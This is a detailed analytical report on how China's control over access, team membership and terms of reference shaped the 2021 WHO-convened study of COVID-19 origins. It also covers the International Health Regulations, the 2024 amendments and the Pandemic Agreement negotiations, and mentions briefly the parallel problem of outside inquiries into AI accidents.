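# The 2021 WHO–China study of COVID-19 origins as a host-controlled investigation, and its lessons for AI inquiries

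## What outside investigators may demand after an outbreak

The WHO-convened Global Study of Origins of SARS-CoV-2 was a joint investigation by China and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, into how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Its China part ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, according to WHO (2021). A team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts spent that time in Wuhan, where doctors first recognised the disease, and weighed four ways the virus could have reached people. They judged a jump through an intermediate animal the most likely, according to *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. They rated a laboratory incident, meaning an accidental infection from research, "extremely unlikely", which Fortune (2021) had already reported from a draft. The dispute began at once.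 The South China Morning Post described scepticism from the United States and others, and a complaint from WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, that the international team had had difficulty getting raw data. Tedros added, in a statement also carried by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), that all hypotheses remained open. Much of the argument since then has been about access, because what the visitors could see depended on what Chinese authorities agreed to show them. Outsiders investigating an accident with an AI system would have the same problem in any country that was free to keep them out.

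### The outbreak and its vocabulary

The first known patients fell ill in December 2019. Many of them had links to Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold seafood and some live wild animals wholesale. The authorities closed it on 1 January 2020. Wuhan also has laboratories that study coronaviruses. The best known is the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), whose scientists had collected bat coronaviruses for years. The market and the WIV both drew suspicion early, and an investigator needs quite different evidence to test each.

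Zoonotic spillover occurs when a virus passes from an animal to a human, directly or through an intermediate host species. To trace it, investigators look for infected animals and the farms and traders that supplied them. For a laboratory incident, they ask which viruses the staff held, who fell ill, and at what biosafety level the staff worked. The levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, to 4, for the most dangerous viruses, which staff handle in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets. The same experiment is more likely to infect someone at level 2 than at level 3.

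Two other kinds of evidence, line lists and serology, bear on both explanations. A line list is a table with one anonymised row per patient, giving dates, symptoms, tests and exposures. With it, outsiders can redo the analysis and check, for example, whether the earliest patients really cluster around the market, which they cannot do from totals alone. Serology means testing blood for antibodies, which can show a past infection even in someone who never felt ill. Testing blood stored before December 2019 can therefore show whether the virus was already spreading.

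### What a host controls

A host-controlled visit is an inspection or study that needs the consent of the state under examination, so it proceeds only on terms the state will accept. These terms can cover the inquiry's scope, team, timing, locations, witnesses and records, and the wording of its report.

Scope matters most, because a question left out of the terms of reference gets no staff or time, and even a very good team will have little to report on it. A host with a say over membership also influences which questions the team is competent to ask. For example, a team without a specialist in laboratory safety will learn little from a laboratory's logbooks.

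A short stay limits how much visiting investigators can check, and a late start lets evidence decay. The joint study in Wuhan began more than a year after the Huanan market closed, which is long enough for cleaners to scrub stalls, traders to get rid of animals, and witnesses to forget what they saw or settle on a version of events.

Once the investigators arrive, the host controls their access to sites and arranges their interviews. They may see an institute but not its freezers, or question a director with an official present. The host may give them raw records or a summary prepared by its own analysts, and errors are very hard to find in a summary. If the report is joint, the host must also agree to its wording.

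A government can run a host-controlled visit in good faith and even open everything to the visitors. But the visitors cannot show that they saw everything, so they cannot clear the government as firmly as it might deserve.

Records are weaker evidence when the laboratory under investigation chooses which ones inspectors read. An observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. Suppose inspectors choose which staff sickness records to read, and suppose (the figures are invented) that those records would look clean 95 per cent of the time if there had been no accident and 30 per cent of the time if there had been one. A clean set then multiplies the odds against an accident by 0.95/0.30, or about three. If the laboratory chooses instead, it can find clean records to hand over in nearly every case, whether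 or not there was an accident, so the ratio drops to about one and the inspectors learn almost nothing, even though the records are genuine.

Refusals are hard to interpret too. Governments withhold files to protect patients' privacy, military secrets or officials' careers, as well as to hide what the inspectors came to find. A refusal may reasonably raise suspicion somewhat, but it doesn't show what the file contains.

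### The rules in force in 2020

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), in force since 2007, set the binding rules between WHO and China when the pandemic began. They mainly cover reporting. Under Article 6, a state must assess events on its territory using a decision chart annexed to the Regulations. Within 24 hours of that assessment, it must notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. It must then keep sending timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including, where possible, laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the source and type of the risk. Article 7 covers unexpected or unusual events "irrespective of origin or source", so it applies to outbreaks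 from laboratory leaks as well as from animals.

A lawyer for the investigators could base an argument on these two articles. The list in Article 6 includes the source of the risk, so a state that knew where an outbreak came from and kept quiet would be hard to defend. But a state has to pass on only the public health information "available to" it, and in practice it is the first judge of how much detail is sufficient. The list does not mention patient-level data, freezer inventories or laboratory notebooks, and neither article obliges a state to look for an origin it has not found.

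Article 9 lets WHO take up reports from other sources without waiting for a state to notify it. Before acting on them, WHO must consult the state concerned and try to obtain verification. Under Article 10, the state then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply whatever public health information is available on the event.

Article 1 of the Regulations defines "verification" as a state providing information to WHO that confirms the status of an event. An arms inspector would call that a declaration and would want to check it. "Inspection" is also a domestic matter under the Regulations. It means an examination by the competent authority or under its supervision, and each state designates its own competent authorities.

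The provisions on visits rest on consent throughout:

- When WHO learns of a possible international emergency, Article 10(3) obliges it to offer to collaborate with the state in assessing the danger. The offer may include international help with on-site assessments, but the national authorities conduct and coordinate them.
- Under Article 13(3), WHO sends teams of experts for on-site assistance at the state's request. Once the Director-General has determined that an international emergency exists, Article 13(4) allows a further offer.
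- If the state declines to collaborate, Article 10(4) says what WHO can do about it. When the size of the risk justifies it, WHO may share the information it already has with other states, taking the refusing state's views into account.

Article 13(5) comes closest to a general duty to help. Under it, when WHO asks, states "should" support the response activities that WHO coordinates, "to the extent possible". This wording encourages help without requiring it. It also covers the response to an outbreak, so it fits poorly with a study of how the outbreak began a year earlier.

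WHO therefore had no right of entry in 2020. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, passed resolution WHA73.1, but it gave nobody a right to enter China. As WHO summarises it, the resolution asked the Director-General to work with countries and two other international agencies to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus and its route into the human population. This wording assumed an animal source. WHO still had to negotiate, and the result was the terms of reference of 31 July 2020.

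There are reasons for this system. WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks early, though doing so often hurts their trade and tourism, and they might report more slowly if they expected foreign inspectors to follow every notification. The Regulations are also meant to apply to every state, and states might not have joined a stricter set. These arguments are reasonable for the first week of an outbreak, when speed matters most and the state's interest in stopping the disease roughly matches everyone else's. They are weaker for a later inquiry into causes, because the outbreak has already been reported and the state may have a lot to lose from the findings. States can agree to give inspectors rights of access, as they have in some arms-control treaties.

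### The 2024 amendments

Member states amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, after the pandemic. WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025) gives 19 September 2025 as the date the amendments entered into force, with a later date for the few states that had rejected an earlier round of changes. The marked-up text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains no power to enter, to inspect or to compel data, and it leaves the definitions of verification and inspection unchanged.

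The amendments mostly strengthen a few verbs. Under Article 10(4), when a state refuses an offer of collaboration and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states. This gives states slightly more reason not to refuse, since a Director-General who stays silent now departs from the rule. But WHO can still share only the information it has, so a state that has disclosed little has little to fear from the change. Under the amended Article 13(3), WHO may send experts after a state accepts an offer as well as after a state makes a request, but it needs the state's consent in both cases.

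Under Article 13(9), states "shall undertake" to support response activities that WHO coordinates. The undertaking is subject to applicable law and available resources, and the measures listed are largely about getting medicines, vaccines and other health products to the countries that need them. The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which carries no investigative power. Article 54 bis sets up a new committee of all the states parties to help with implementation, with a mandate that is facilitative, consultative and non-punitive.

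### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. The text published by WHO (2025) contains no procedure for investigating where a pandemic came from. Article 4(2)(i) requires each party's prevention plans to cover laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, in accordance with national law and subject to available resources. Outsiders do not check the result, and parties report on their own implementation under Article 21, within the limits of their domestic confidentiality law. The mechanism that is to support implementation under Article 19 must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive", and can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes between two states go to arbitration only if both agree in writing.

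Under Article 22(2), nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat or its Director-General authority to prescribe a party's laws or policies, or to require a party to take specific actions. The clause's examples are travel bans, vaccination mandates, therapeutic or diagnostic measures and lockdowns, but its general wording would also deny WHO the authority to order a party to open a laboratory or release patient files.

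The part of the agreement most relevant to evidence is Article 12, which sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make available to WHO a targeted 20 per cent of their production as it is made, at least half of that as a donation. States have yet to finish the annex that will contain the details, and under Article 31 the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. As of December 2026, no state has been able to sign.

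The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was first due at the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In September, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that nearly all the regional blocs speaking at the start of the eighth round of negotiations had raised the issue of contracts. That round also covered what a party must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, and which laboratories and sequence databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). It ended without consensus. In the ninth round, from 2 to 13 November, negotiators made what Brazil's ambassador called considerable progress on access and benefits, but they did not reach agreement (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). They plan further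 rounds in January, February and March, and the new target is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

A finished annex would help an origins inquiry somewhat. Early genomes allow outside scientists to estimate when a virus began to spread among people and how its first lineages are related, and a working system could give them those genomes within days. But Article 12 covers only pathogen materials and sequences, so investigators would still need the host's permission to see patient records, market sales books and laboratory notebooks, or to interview staff. Even genome sharing is some way from becoming a treaty duty, because countries will sign the agreement only after the annex is finished, and the agreement enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification.

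## The terms WHO and China agreed in 2020

WHO tried to send scientists to the source of the outbreak within weeks of its discovery. On 23 January 2020 the emergency committee that advises the Director-General could not agree whether to declare an international emergency, but it urged WHO to send a mission of foreign and Chinese experts. The mission would "review and support efforts" to find the animal source, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). Five days later Tedros met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, and Xi agreed to a visit.

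### The February 2020 mission

The mission ran from 16 to 24 February with 13 international and 12 Chinese members, and it did not look for the source of the virus. The New York Times' *In Hunt for Virus Source, W.H.O. Let China Take Charge* (2020) reported that WHO's leaders had ruled this out before the full team gathered in Beijing, by accepting terms that excluded the animal source and China's early handling of the outbreak. Dale Fisher, a professor of medicine in Singapore who took part, told the newspaper that the team was not there to look at animal origins.

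The mission's official goal, to rapidly inform the next steps in the response in China and elsewhere (WHO, 2020), fits this account. Its four main objectives, which WHO reprinted in the 2021 joint report, were to understand the outbreak and its containment, share knowledge, recommend adjustments to control measures, and set research priorities.

There were reasons for these priorities. In mid-February the disease had killed only three people outside China, and other governments needed to know how to contain it. WHO told The New York Times that it had concentrated on helping all countries prepare. But the programme had at one stage included the virus's origins. *Toxic*, a 2024 Associated Press investigation that drew on draft agendas, reports that nearly all of those items were dropped. It also reports that China's Foreign Ministry decided the terms and that China refused a visa to Peter Ben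 Embarek, then WHO's leading expert on animal viruses.

The agreed plan also left out Wuhan, which was under lockdown. Once in China, the members decided that nobody would believe a mission that had not visited the city, so three Chinese and three international experts went there by special train. The New York Times reported that they stayed about a day, saw two hospitals and did not go to the Huanan market. *The China-WHO joint expert mission on COVID-19 visits Wuhan* (2020), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a fuller trip on 22 and 23 February, with a stop at the provincial disease-control centre and talks with provincial officials.

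Chinese officials also had a say in the mission's report. Bruce Aylward, who led the international side, wrote to colleagues that he and his Chinese counterpart, the epidemiologist Liang Wannian, had agreed on an addition as the best way to "meet China's need for a strong assessment of its response". U.S. Right to Know's *Emails raise questions about China's sway over first WHO mission on COVID-19* published the exchange, in which other members advised Aylward to tone the text down. In at least three places, the finished report attributed the outbreak to an animal source, though it also stated that nobody had identified the host and left the search for it to China.

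Other governments did not know what WHO had agreed to. When US health officials asked two American scientists from the mission about the origin of the virus, one replied that they would have to look at the terms of reference, which the officials had never seen.

### The Assembly's two requests

By spring several governments wanted something firmer. In April Australia called for an independent investigation, which infuriated the Chinese government, and the US president, Donald Trump, asserted that the virus had probably come from a Wuhan laboratory. European governments drafted a compromise, which the World Health Assembly adopted by consensus on 19 May as resolution WHA73.1. PAHO's *Historic health assembly ends with global commitment to COVID-19 response* (2020) reports that the resolution had more than 130 co-sponsors, and Devex's *Governments strike a deal on COVID-19 review, equal treatment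 access* notes that it was non-binding.

The World Health Assembly's *COVID-19 response* (2020) contains two separate requests to the Director-General that bear on an inquiry. In paragraph 9(6), the Assembly asks him to find the "zoonotic source" of the virus and its "route of introduction" to humans, including the possible role of intermediate hosts, and suggests means such as "scientific and collaborative field missions". In paragraph 9(10), it asks for an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the response to the pandemic, covering WHO's powers and actions, the working of the International Health Regulations, and WHO's part in the wider United Nations effort.

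The resolution uses the words "impartial" and "independent" only in the paragraph on the response, so a government that wanted an independent search for the source had little in the text to rely on. The evaluation went to a panel co-chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly Debate On Improving Emergency Response* described the panel's task as assessing how countries and WHO had responded, and reported that member states wanted another committee to look into origins.

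"Zoonotic source" could arguably cover a researcher who caught a bat virus during fieldwork, since the virus would still have come from an animal and the laboratory's expedition could be called its "route of introduction". But the rest of paragraph 9(6) is about intermediate hosts, animal reservoirs and preventing further zoonotic disease, and it does not mention laboratories. Anyone choosing experts and studies to match it would choose veterinarians and market surveys. The wording was understandable, because most scientists in the field thought an animal origin much more likely. But it built the expected answer into the question when nobody outside China had examined the early cases or the market.

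The resolution was also weak on timing and information. Some countries wanted an inquiry to start immediately and China objected, a former senior US official told The Wall Street Journal for its 2021 investigation, *How The WHO's Hunt For Covid's Origins Stumbled In China*. The adopted paragraph on the source gives no starting date. The Director-General only had to report on the whole resolution to the next Assembly, a year later. Paragraph 7(10) calls on states to give WHO detailed information "as required by" the Regulations, so their duties did not change.

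### Three weeks in July

At the end of June, Tedros told reporters that a small team would go to China to prepare the work (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Organization Will Send Scoping Mission To China*, 2020). WHO sent two people, Olivier le Polain and Ben Embarek, whom China now let in. According to *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins*, published by China's state news agency Xinhua, they held 16 meetings with Chinese experts between arriving on 11 July and leaving on 2 August.

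The two WHO experts spent two of their three weeks in China in quarantine and never went to Wuhan. Their Chinese colleagues presented results on the early cases, the market samples, the monitoring of wild animals and food safety, and set out the main hypotheses. The experts also requested and held a video conference with the team of Shi Zhengli, who studies bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They therefore had to plan the Wuhan investigation largely from the host's presentations.

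WHO and China even disagreed about where the study should start. Chinese officials told WHO to begin in Europe, where researchers had reported traces of the virus in sewage from 2019. WHO complained of delays in a letter described to The New York Times. It insisted on starting in Wuhan because the first known infections were there, and it prevailed.

### When other governments saw the text

The terms of reference are dated 31 July 2020. In August WHO discussed them publicly but did not release them. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, Tedros said WHO and Chinese experts had drafted terms for an international team "led by WHO", and his emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, said the work would begin with a detailed study of the first cases. Several governments asked for the document, and WHO repeatedly declined to provide it.

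WHO published the terms in early November 2020. It had told The New York Times on 30 October that it would soon do so, and they were still secret when the newspaper's article appeared on 2 November. *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins* (Nebehay, 2020) reported that on 10 November Garrett Grigsby of the US health department complained to the World Health Assembly that member states had learned of the terms only a few days before. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, described them as "published" when reporting on the same meeting. About three months passed between the date on the document and its release. Drafting may have taken up some of that time, since a copy in circulation is headed "final draft" and a WHO release reprinted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus* said the terms were completed in the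 fall of 2020.

By November it was late to object, because WHO had picked the outside experts, China had accepted the list on 15 October, and the two sides had held their first online meeting. Grigsby also said that the terms appeared inconsistent with the mandate from member states, but did not explain how. On the source of the virus, the terms follow paragraph 9(6) closely. Grigsby may have meant the independent evaluation, but that was a separate request.

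US officials had wanted WHO to consult its executive board of 34 governments during the negotiations, but it did not. WHO spokesman Tarik Jasarevic told The Wall Street Journal that WHO normally settles such terms with the host government alone. This may be adequate for a routine visit to help with an outbreak, but it left WHO negotiating with China alone over an inquiry that more than a hundred other states had asked for.

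### What the terms contain

Much of the nine-page WHO (2020) document is scientific background. It records that ten stallholders at the Huanan market were trading live wild animals in late December 2019. None of 336 samples from animals had tested positive for the virus, against 69 of 842 samples from surfaces, drains and other parts of the market. Sixty-one of the 69 came from its western wing. According to the document, these results were difficult to interpret because nobody had established which animals and goods were on sale or what share of them was available for testing. The drafters therefore knew in July 2020 which market records an inquiry would need.

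Four clauses set the character of the study.

Under the terms, the search for the virus's origin is "not bound to any location" and may move as evidence comes in. This is sound epidemiology, since a city with good hospitals can be the first to notice a disease that began elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported that China had demanded this provision. It gave China grounds to argue at any point that investigators should look in another country next. The terms don't specify how to decide when the work in Wuhan is complete enough to move on.

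The terms call for an open-minded approach, "not excluding any hypothesis" that could help to narrow the research. But they list only three ways the outbreak might have started in Wuhan: a person infected elsewhere, contact with an infected animal or, "less likely", contact with contaminated products. The list does not include a laboratory incident. An investigator could cite the clause on hypotheses to justify asking about laboratories, but the plan contains no study designed to answer such questions.

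**Existing work.** The study would "augment, rather than duplicate" any research already under way when the international team began. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it discourages outsiders from redoing an analysis to check it. The New York Times reported, from an executive summary it had obtained, that Chinese scientists would lead Phase 1 while outsiders reviewed their work remotely. The published terms are less blunt. Under them, the team would help with study protocols and contribute to Phase 1 "where needed". In practice, the summary was accurate. Chinese researchers carried out the studies, and the international team reviewed the results in meetings before and during the visit, according to WHO.

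Under the terms, China and WHO should both agree on the final composition of the team. The Wall Street Journal called this a veto. Jasarevic replied that China took no part in WHO's selection and objected to nobody. Both can be true, because WHO needed China's agreement and so had reason to avoid choosing people China would refuse. The terms also use "international team" for a group that includes experts from China, so a task given to the "international team" is not reserved for experts from elsewhere.

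The Phase 1 studies themselves made up a serious programme:

- **Earlier illness and death.** Researchers would search hospital records from before December 2019 for cases resembling COVID-19, and test stored samples where these existed. They would also compare disease surveillance for the second half of 2019 with earlier years, and examine death registers.
- **The first patients.** Interviews would cover travel, work, markets, contact with animals and social contacts.
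- **Stored blood.** Researchers would run serology on samples from the weeks and months before December 2019, with attention to groups such as frontline, laboratory and farm workers.
- **A comparison with the general population.** Researchers would compare the exposures of people who fell ill in 2019 with those of, for instance, a random sample of residents. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether an exposure common among patients was also common among everyone else.
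- **The markets.** The team would map what the Huanan market sold in late November and December 2019, including its animals, and trace the suppliers. From this it would draw up a list of high-risk animals and a plan for sampling them.
- **Sewage.** Laboratories would test frozen samples for traces of the virus from before December 2019.

The programme was expected to produce detailed reports, a list of gaps in knowledge, working hypotheses, and plans for the longer Phase 2 studies in China or elsewhere. With good data from this work, investigators could have learned a lot about when the virus began to spread and whether it first spread at the market, but parts of the work were still unfinished when the visitors arrived.

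### What the terms leave out

The plan does not provide for a laboratory audit, such as inspecting a laboratory, reading its notebooks, listing the viruses in its freezers or checking its safety records. It mentions laboratory workers once, as an example of a group whose stored blood might be worth testing. The expertise listed for the team ranges from epidemiology and virology to food safety but does not include laboratory biosafety. In a commentary in Nature after the visit, the international team wrote that its talks with scientists at Wuhan's institutes had "exceeded our original mandate", as quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in 'ugly' meeting*. That is a fair reading of the terms, despite the promise to exclude no hypothesis.

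The 2020 terms did not give the international team a right to raw data. They refer to reviews of records and to detailed reports, but do not say who may see the records, and they mention neither a line list nor notes of patient interviews. The team had to ask for these once its members were in quarantine in Wuhan. Their January 2021 workplan, printed among the WHO annexes, includes a line list of possible early cases, a review of raw interview data, and questions about sick leave among staff at Wuhan's major laboratories, with some items beginning "Kindly provide". If China refused, the team had no agreed text to cite.

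The terms set no deadline for the Phase 1 studies, the Phase 2 plans or the whole team's visit to China, which is to take place "at an appropriate time". A host could therefore delay the work without breaking the agreement, while the evidence decayed.

The terms have no rule for cases where the Chinese and international experts read the evidence differently, or where one side refuses a request. They do not mention voting, separate conclusions or an outside referee. The January workplan filled the gap by having the entire team review and endorse every output. The team was split evenly between Chinese and international experts, and neither half could publish a finding in the joint report that the other half rejected. A sentence allowing members to record a dissent would have let readers see where the two halves differed.

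The workplan also left the sites to visit and the people to interview to be decided in the first week of joint work. The terms set no consequence if either side failed to do what it had agreed.

### Access or influence

WHO officials defended the arrangement by telling The Wall Street Journal that the mission's mandate was to design and recommend studies, and that it had never been an investigation, let alone a forensic audit of laboratories. The broader argument for soft terms is that China would not have allowed a visit on stricter ones. WHO had no right of entry and could offer Beijing little except a respectable process, and Beijing had shown with Australia how it treated demands for an independent inquiry. According to Associated Press, Chinese officials told WHO that blood tests on WIV staff were negative, then balked when WHO pressed for an independent audit, and demanded that it investigate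 the United States and other countries too. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist on the 2021 team who had also worked on WHO's inquiry into SARS, a related disease, said that no outsider can just walk into a country and ask to see its records.

Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, told The New York Times that WHO puts access to the country first, but "if you do that to the bitter end, you lose soft power." WHO has no inspectors or penalties, so it bargains mainly with its reputation. It can threaten to say publicly that a government is holding back, but the threat is weaker if it has spent months praising that government. In January 2020, WHO officials complained privately about China's delays in sharing data while the organisation publicly praised China's speed, according to leaked recordings described in Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced 'Considerable Frustration'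 With China's Delays*. The letter about the July delays also stayed private.

In 2003, by contrast, WHO put public pressure on China for concealing the SARS outbreak. After WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, criticised China publicly, it began to cooperate and soon admitted international teams to look for the animal source. This is the best evidence that pressure can work, but it is a single case. Associated Press points out that both China and WHO had different leaders in 2020 and that international tensions were worse. The United States, the member most willing to press China, announced ten days after the May resolution that it would leave WHO, and European governments were reluctant to antagonise a major trading partner. Tedros told colleagues that he felt caught between two playground bullies.

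Demanding a full audit of the WIV would probably have ended the talks. It seems much less likely that China would have walked away over a completion date for Phase 1 or a clause allowing dissent. Publishing the terms in August would have revealed only what China had already accepted, and it would have given other governments until the end of September, when WHO sent Beijing its list of experts, to ask for changes. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law who has advised WHO, thought that consulting the executive board would have "hugely strengthened the WHO's hand politically". Gostin had called the February report a whitewash, but accepted that it was the best WHO could negotiate with Xi. When WHO negotiated the July terms, it had the backing of a resolution from its whole membership, but it did not include other member states in the negotiations.

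## The team, the schedule and the laboratory visits

WHO started recruiting on 17 August 2020 through its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which lends specialists to countries during epidemics. Member states proposed further candidates. In September the WHO secretariat compared all the candidates with a list of the skills it wanted, in epidemiology, data science, laboratory testing, food safety and animal health. It also considered geography and gender. It sent ten names to Beijing on 30 September, and according to WHO, the Chinese government replied on 15 October that it had no objection. Like the terms, the list left out laboratory biosafety, so WHO did not look for people with experience of inspecting laboratories or investigating laboratory accidents.

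### Who sat on the joint team

The ten experts came from Australia, Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Sudan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. WHO filled the other seven international places with its own people and experts connected with the World Organisation for Animal Health. The seven included Ben Embarek, who led the international side, and a rapporteur, so the even split of 17 international and 17 Chinese members slightly overstates how many outside scientists took part.

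The membership list in the WHO annexes shows that at least eight of the 17 Chinese members worked for the centres for disease control (CDCs), the public health agencies that had handled the outbreak. One was Zhang Xianfeng, director-general of the CDC for Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. Two of Zhang's colleagues and an official from Wuhan's city CDC were also members. The team later visited the laboratories of both centres, and one of these colleagues, Huo Xixiang, gave the team its presentation on the Hubei laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had nobody on the team.

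All 34 members served in a personal capacity, had equal status and reached every conclusion jointly. This arrangement is fair when epidemiologists compare death statistics. But the team also had to judge whether the Wuhan CDC's laboratory could have started the outbreak, and a Wuhan CDC official had as much say on that question as any outsider.

Members of the international team had to give a confidentiality undertaking before WHO completed their appointment, but several still talked to reporters at length afterwards. WHO's annexes reproduce only seven of the 15 presentations listed in the main report. According to a note, the team lacked permission to publish some presentations. The missing eight include both presentations by WIV scientists and both on the Huanan market.

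### A member with ties to the institute

Critics objected most to Peter Daszak, president of the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation. He had worked for years with WIV scientists on bat coronaviruses. During the visit, WIV staff named EcoHealth as their collaborator in the United States, funded by two American government agencies. On the joint team, Daszak led the international side of the group studying animals and the environment.

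U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has sued the US government for records on the subject, has published much of the case against Daszak's selection. It reports that his joint projects with the WIV included engineering hybrid coronaviruses that were deadlier and more infectious than the natural viruses they were based on. Daszak had also taken a side before the study began. Emails the group obtained show that he organised a February 2020 letter in the medical journal The Lancet that cast the idea of a laboratory origin as a conspiracy theory. If the virus had come from the WIV, Daszak's research programme would have come under suspicion and his public position would have been wrong.

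Daszak replied to such criticism in March 2021 at a webinar held by Chatham House, a London policy institute. He pointed out that his organisation had repeatedly warned of just such an outbreak and was now under attack for the research behind the warnings. He trusted the scientific process to deal with the suspicion, because researchers publish their data and others repeat the work. John Watson, a British epidemiologist on the team, added that the ten outside experts were not beholden to WHO or to their own countries.

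The objection was about Daszak's ties to an institute, which Watson's point doesn't address. Daszak's point is good wherever the data are public, but much of the evidence about the WIV was not public.

WHO asked the international experts to declare their interests, assessed the declarations and found that none would interfere with the "independence and transparency of the work". It shared the declarations with the whole team. The joint report's passage on them does not name the interests or the people who held them, and it mentions no limits on what any member could work on. Readers therefore could not take a member's ties into account, as the member's colleagues could.

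There was a reasonable case for having Daszak in Wuhan. Few outsiders knew the WIV's bat research as well, and a team without biosafety specialists needed people who could ask informed questions. WHO could still have used his knowledge by having him brief the team as a witness and leaving the judgement about the laboratories to others.

### Four weeks in Wuhan

The Chinese and international experts met online from October to December 2020. The Himalayan Times reported that the international team's visit to Wuhan followed months of negotiations. The team's departure was delayed in early January 2021 because China had not yet finalised permission for it to enter. The team arrived on 14 January and spent the next 14 days in quarantine, working with the Chinese side only by video. Chinese health rules required monitoring for another 14 days, so the two sides planned and agreed every site visit,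 meeting and interview in advance.

Marion Koopmans, the Dutch virologist who led the international side of the genetics group, told Chatham House that the rules became stricter for the second fortnight because cases had risen again. She doubted that the team could have moved about freely anyway, with so many reporters following it. She missed the informal side of such missions, like dinners where colleagues keep talking. Watson found the work slow because of the quarantine and the need for interpreters.

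The site visits took place on seven consecutive days:

| Date (2021) | Place | What the team found there |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January, afternoon | Xinhua Hospital | The doctor who had reported the first cluster, and a patient who fell ill on 8 December 2019 |
| 30 January, morning | Jinyintan Hospital | The infectious-disease hospital that took in the early patients |
| 30 January, afternoon | COVID-19 exhibition | Displays about the epidemic |
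| 31 January, morning | Baishazhou market | A wholesale market supplying 70 per cent of Wuhan's frozen food |
| 31 January, afternoon | Huanan market | Closed stalls, the manager, traders and two neighbours |
| 1 February | Hubei CDC and Wuhan CDC | Officials and laboratories, with half a day for each centre |
| 2 February, morning | Hubei Animal CDC | The province's veterinary laboratories |
| 3 February | WIV | Senior scientists and the level-4 laboratory |
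| 4 February | Jianxinyuan Community Centre | Survivors, volunteers and a bereaved resident |

The itinerary comes to about ten half-days, or five working days out of 28. The team spent one half-day at the exhibition, which Daszak called a museum in *WHO Mission*, a set of slides about the trip. It spent another at the community centre, where residents talked mostly about lockdown. That left roughly four days for the hospitals, markets and laboratories. Experts from a university, the city's blood centre and another hospital also came to the team's hotel between 4 and 6 February. The team was scheduled to write the report from 8 to 10 February, and it announced its conclusions to the press on the 9th.

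Reporters asked whether China had struck places off the list. Daszak was emphatic at Chatham House that it had not. He said the team had sent its hosts a list of sites and people during quarantine, "and none were refused and we got to them all." A footnote in the joint report from WHO notes a slight exception, a talk by a researcher from Huazhong Agricultural University that replaced a visit there. Otherwise nobody on the team has contradicted Daszak, and the itinerary included the places that mattered most. The host had more influence over what happened at each stop than over where the team went.

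At the Huanan market, for example, the visitors met the manager, two vendors, two suppliers of frozen goods, some regulators and two neighbours who had answered a "community invitation" to attend. According to the site reports published by WHO, both neighbours had shopped there for decades and gave very similar accounts of a clean market where they had never seen anyone sell live animals. The manager also denied any trade in live animals, but mentioned ten shops that had sold frozen wildlife products. Yet the terms that WHO and China had agreed six months earlier recorded ten stallholders trading live wild animals there, and the visitors themselves saw tanks suitable for live fish, turtles and amphibians. In some alleys they smelled animals and disinfectant, which the manager later put down to rotten meat. This doesn't show that the neighbours lied, since a shopper can easily miss a few stalls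 in a large market. But the visitors had not chosen the witnesses and had no sales records to check their accounts against.

### A morning at the Wuhan Institute of Virology

The team reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV) at about 9.30 a.m. on 3 February, according to DW's *WHO experts visit Wuhan research lab* (2021). The South China Morning Post's *‘Interesting day’ for WHO Covid-19 team at China’s Wuhan virology lab* reported that the team stayed for about three and a half hours, while other reporters on the scene said around three. Health Policy Watch's *WHO China Team Visits Lab at Centre of Conspiracies* reported 13 visiting experts.

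WHO's annexes include a four-page record of the meeting. It lists eight WIV participants, all professors, and no technicians or students, who would normally do much of the bench work. Yuan Zhiming, who directed the laboratory, showed the visitors round the level-4 facility. Wang Yanyi, the institute's director, introduced its staff and work and ended by appealing to the visitors to endorse the institute's application to become a WHO collaborating centre. She also hoped the visit would help defuse the theories about the institute.

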